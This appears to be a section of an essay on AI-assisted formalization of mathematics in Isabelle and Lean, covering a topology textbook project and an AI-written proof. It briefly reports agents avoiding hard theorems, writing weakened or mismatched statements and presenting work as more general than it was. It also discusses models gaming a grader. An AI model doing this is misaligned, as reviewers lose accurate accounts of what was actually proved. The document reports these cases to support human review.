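The topology formalization in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* has 85,472 lines and took 24 active days in March and April 2026. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the definitions and theorem statements, and proved the results in the first three of the seven chapters. Claude Opus 4.6 then proved the rest. This second phase would have cost $8,895 at list prices, but cost about $160 with a monthly subscription.

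People still had to supervise the work. Of the 764 messages sent to the agent in the second phase, 635 were scripted prompts to read its instructions and continue. People wrote the other 129, including 59 corrections. The most common problem was that the agent used proof methods that ran far too long. It also tended to skip difficult theorems and look for easier ones.

The agent's instructions required a workflow based on step checks. Once Isabelle had checked the structure of a proof with `sorry` at every step, the agent ran Sledgehammer on all the steps, for up to ten seconds each, and inserted the proofs it found. If a step failed, the agent split it into smaller ones and tried again. The finished text has more than 16,000 `have` steps. Whole-proof formalization therefore used many step checks here rather than replacing them. Unlike a checker of someone else's solution, though, the agent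 could change the steps.

Human reviewers later compared three chapters with the book in detail and sampled the others. They found no false theorems, but several definitions and statements didn't match the book:

- A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X that meets certain conditions. The formal definition doesn't require the members of the collection to be subsets of X. It therefore accepts a "topology" on {0} that contains the set {1}.
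- The book's Lemma 23.1 gives a useful test for whether part of a space is connected. The formal lemma with that number only restates the definition of connectedness.
- The book's Theorem 26.7 covers products of any finite number of compact spaces, but the formal version covers only two.

Isabelle accepts all of this without a `sorry`, so people still have to compare the definitions and theorem statements with the book.

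### Checking an AI-written proof

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* reports a test of whole-proof formalization on a new proof written by an AI agent. The proof concerns a procedure that Isabelle uses to print formulas, which leaves out as many type labels as it can but keeps enough for Isabelle to recover the same formula when it reads the text back. A human expert and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 independently proved in ordinary mathematical language that the procedure works. A separate agent then formalized both proofs.

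| | Human-written proof | AI-written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the proof | About five days of human work | $70, two hours of computation and a day of human review |
| Length in Isabelle | 1,938 lines | 2,071 lines |
| Cost of formalizing it | $139 | $140 |
| Human review of the formalization | Less feedback needed | More feedback and more rounds |

The agent also reviewed its own drafts and simulated peer reviewers. This caught some mistakes but missed significant ones. For example, one theorem in the first draft was trivially true as the agent had stated it. Human reviewers found such problems over several rounds, which is further evidence that a model's approval of its own proof isn't enough.

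People had already corrected the AI-written proof before formalization began, so the experiment shows that Isabelle can confirm a corrected proof and that an agent can fill in the missing details. It doesn't measure how often formalization would catch an error that reviewers had missed.

Here too, the remaining problems were in the formal statements. In the first formal version of the AI-written proof, the agent proved the main theorems under general assumptions but never showed that the procedure met them. In the formalization of the human-written proof, the agent assumed properties of a test before defining it. Someone could have derived a contradiction from those assumptions, although the agent hadn't. Reviewers spotted both problems, and the agent fixed them. Reviewers also repeatedly objected that the formalization of the AI-written proof was presented as covering any order of the labels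 but processed them in one fixed order. That problem remains unfixed.

This still saved the reviewers a lot of work, because they no longer had to check the proofs line by line and could concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements.

### Are step checks being overtaken?

Whole-proof formalization is clearly better for deciding whether a theorem is true than a set of separate step checks, which can overlook open assumptions and missing cases. AI proofs of major results now come with complete Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) reports this in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* for the two November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Length isn't always an obstacle either. The AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

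When formal libraries don't cover the mathematics, a prover often can't check the individual steps either, but a model grader can still read them. Step checks are therefore useful in fewer cases as a separate method of judging finished solutions, and stronger models will probably reduce that number further.

A formal proof of the theorem doesn't show that the written argument is right, since an agent may repair a wrong step while formalizing the argument, as Codex did in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. A complete formalization also may not help a reader understand the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that OpenAI's proof of a problem Yuen had worked on is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists, but still expects to need time to understand it.

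Step checks remain useful while someone is writing a proof, because a mistake is easiest to fix before other steps depend on it. This applies to students, as in the LeanSide course, and to agents like the one that formalized the topology textbook. A model grader can also give feedback at this stage, but an agent writing formal proofs still has to check whether Isabelle accepts the step.

Step checks by a prover are also useful for training. A model rewarded by a grader can learn to write steps that the grader wrongly approves, while a prover's kernel accepts only valid formal proofs. The model could still exploit bad translations of its steps into formal language, so this advantage is greatest when it writes the formal steps itself. A prover can also label many thousands of steps with little effort, including failed ones that a finished formalization leaves out.

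A grader and a prover together look more promising than either one alone for finding errors in ordinary mathematical writing. If a long paper depends on one difficult inequality, for example, Isabelle could check the inequality while a grader reads the rest, which would take much less work than formalizing the whole paper. Pseudo-Formalization would be a convenient starting point because its modules already include explicit premises and conclusions. Barkallah and colleagues regard their method and formalization as complementary, and Saldivar and Slivinski suggest adding a formal prover to Theoria for the steps that the prover can handle.
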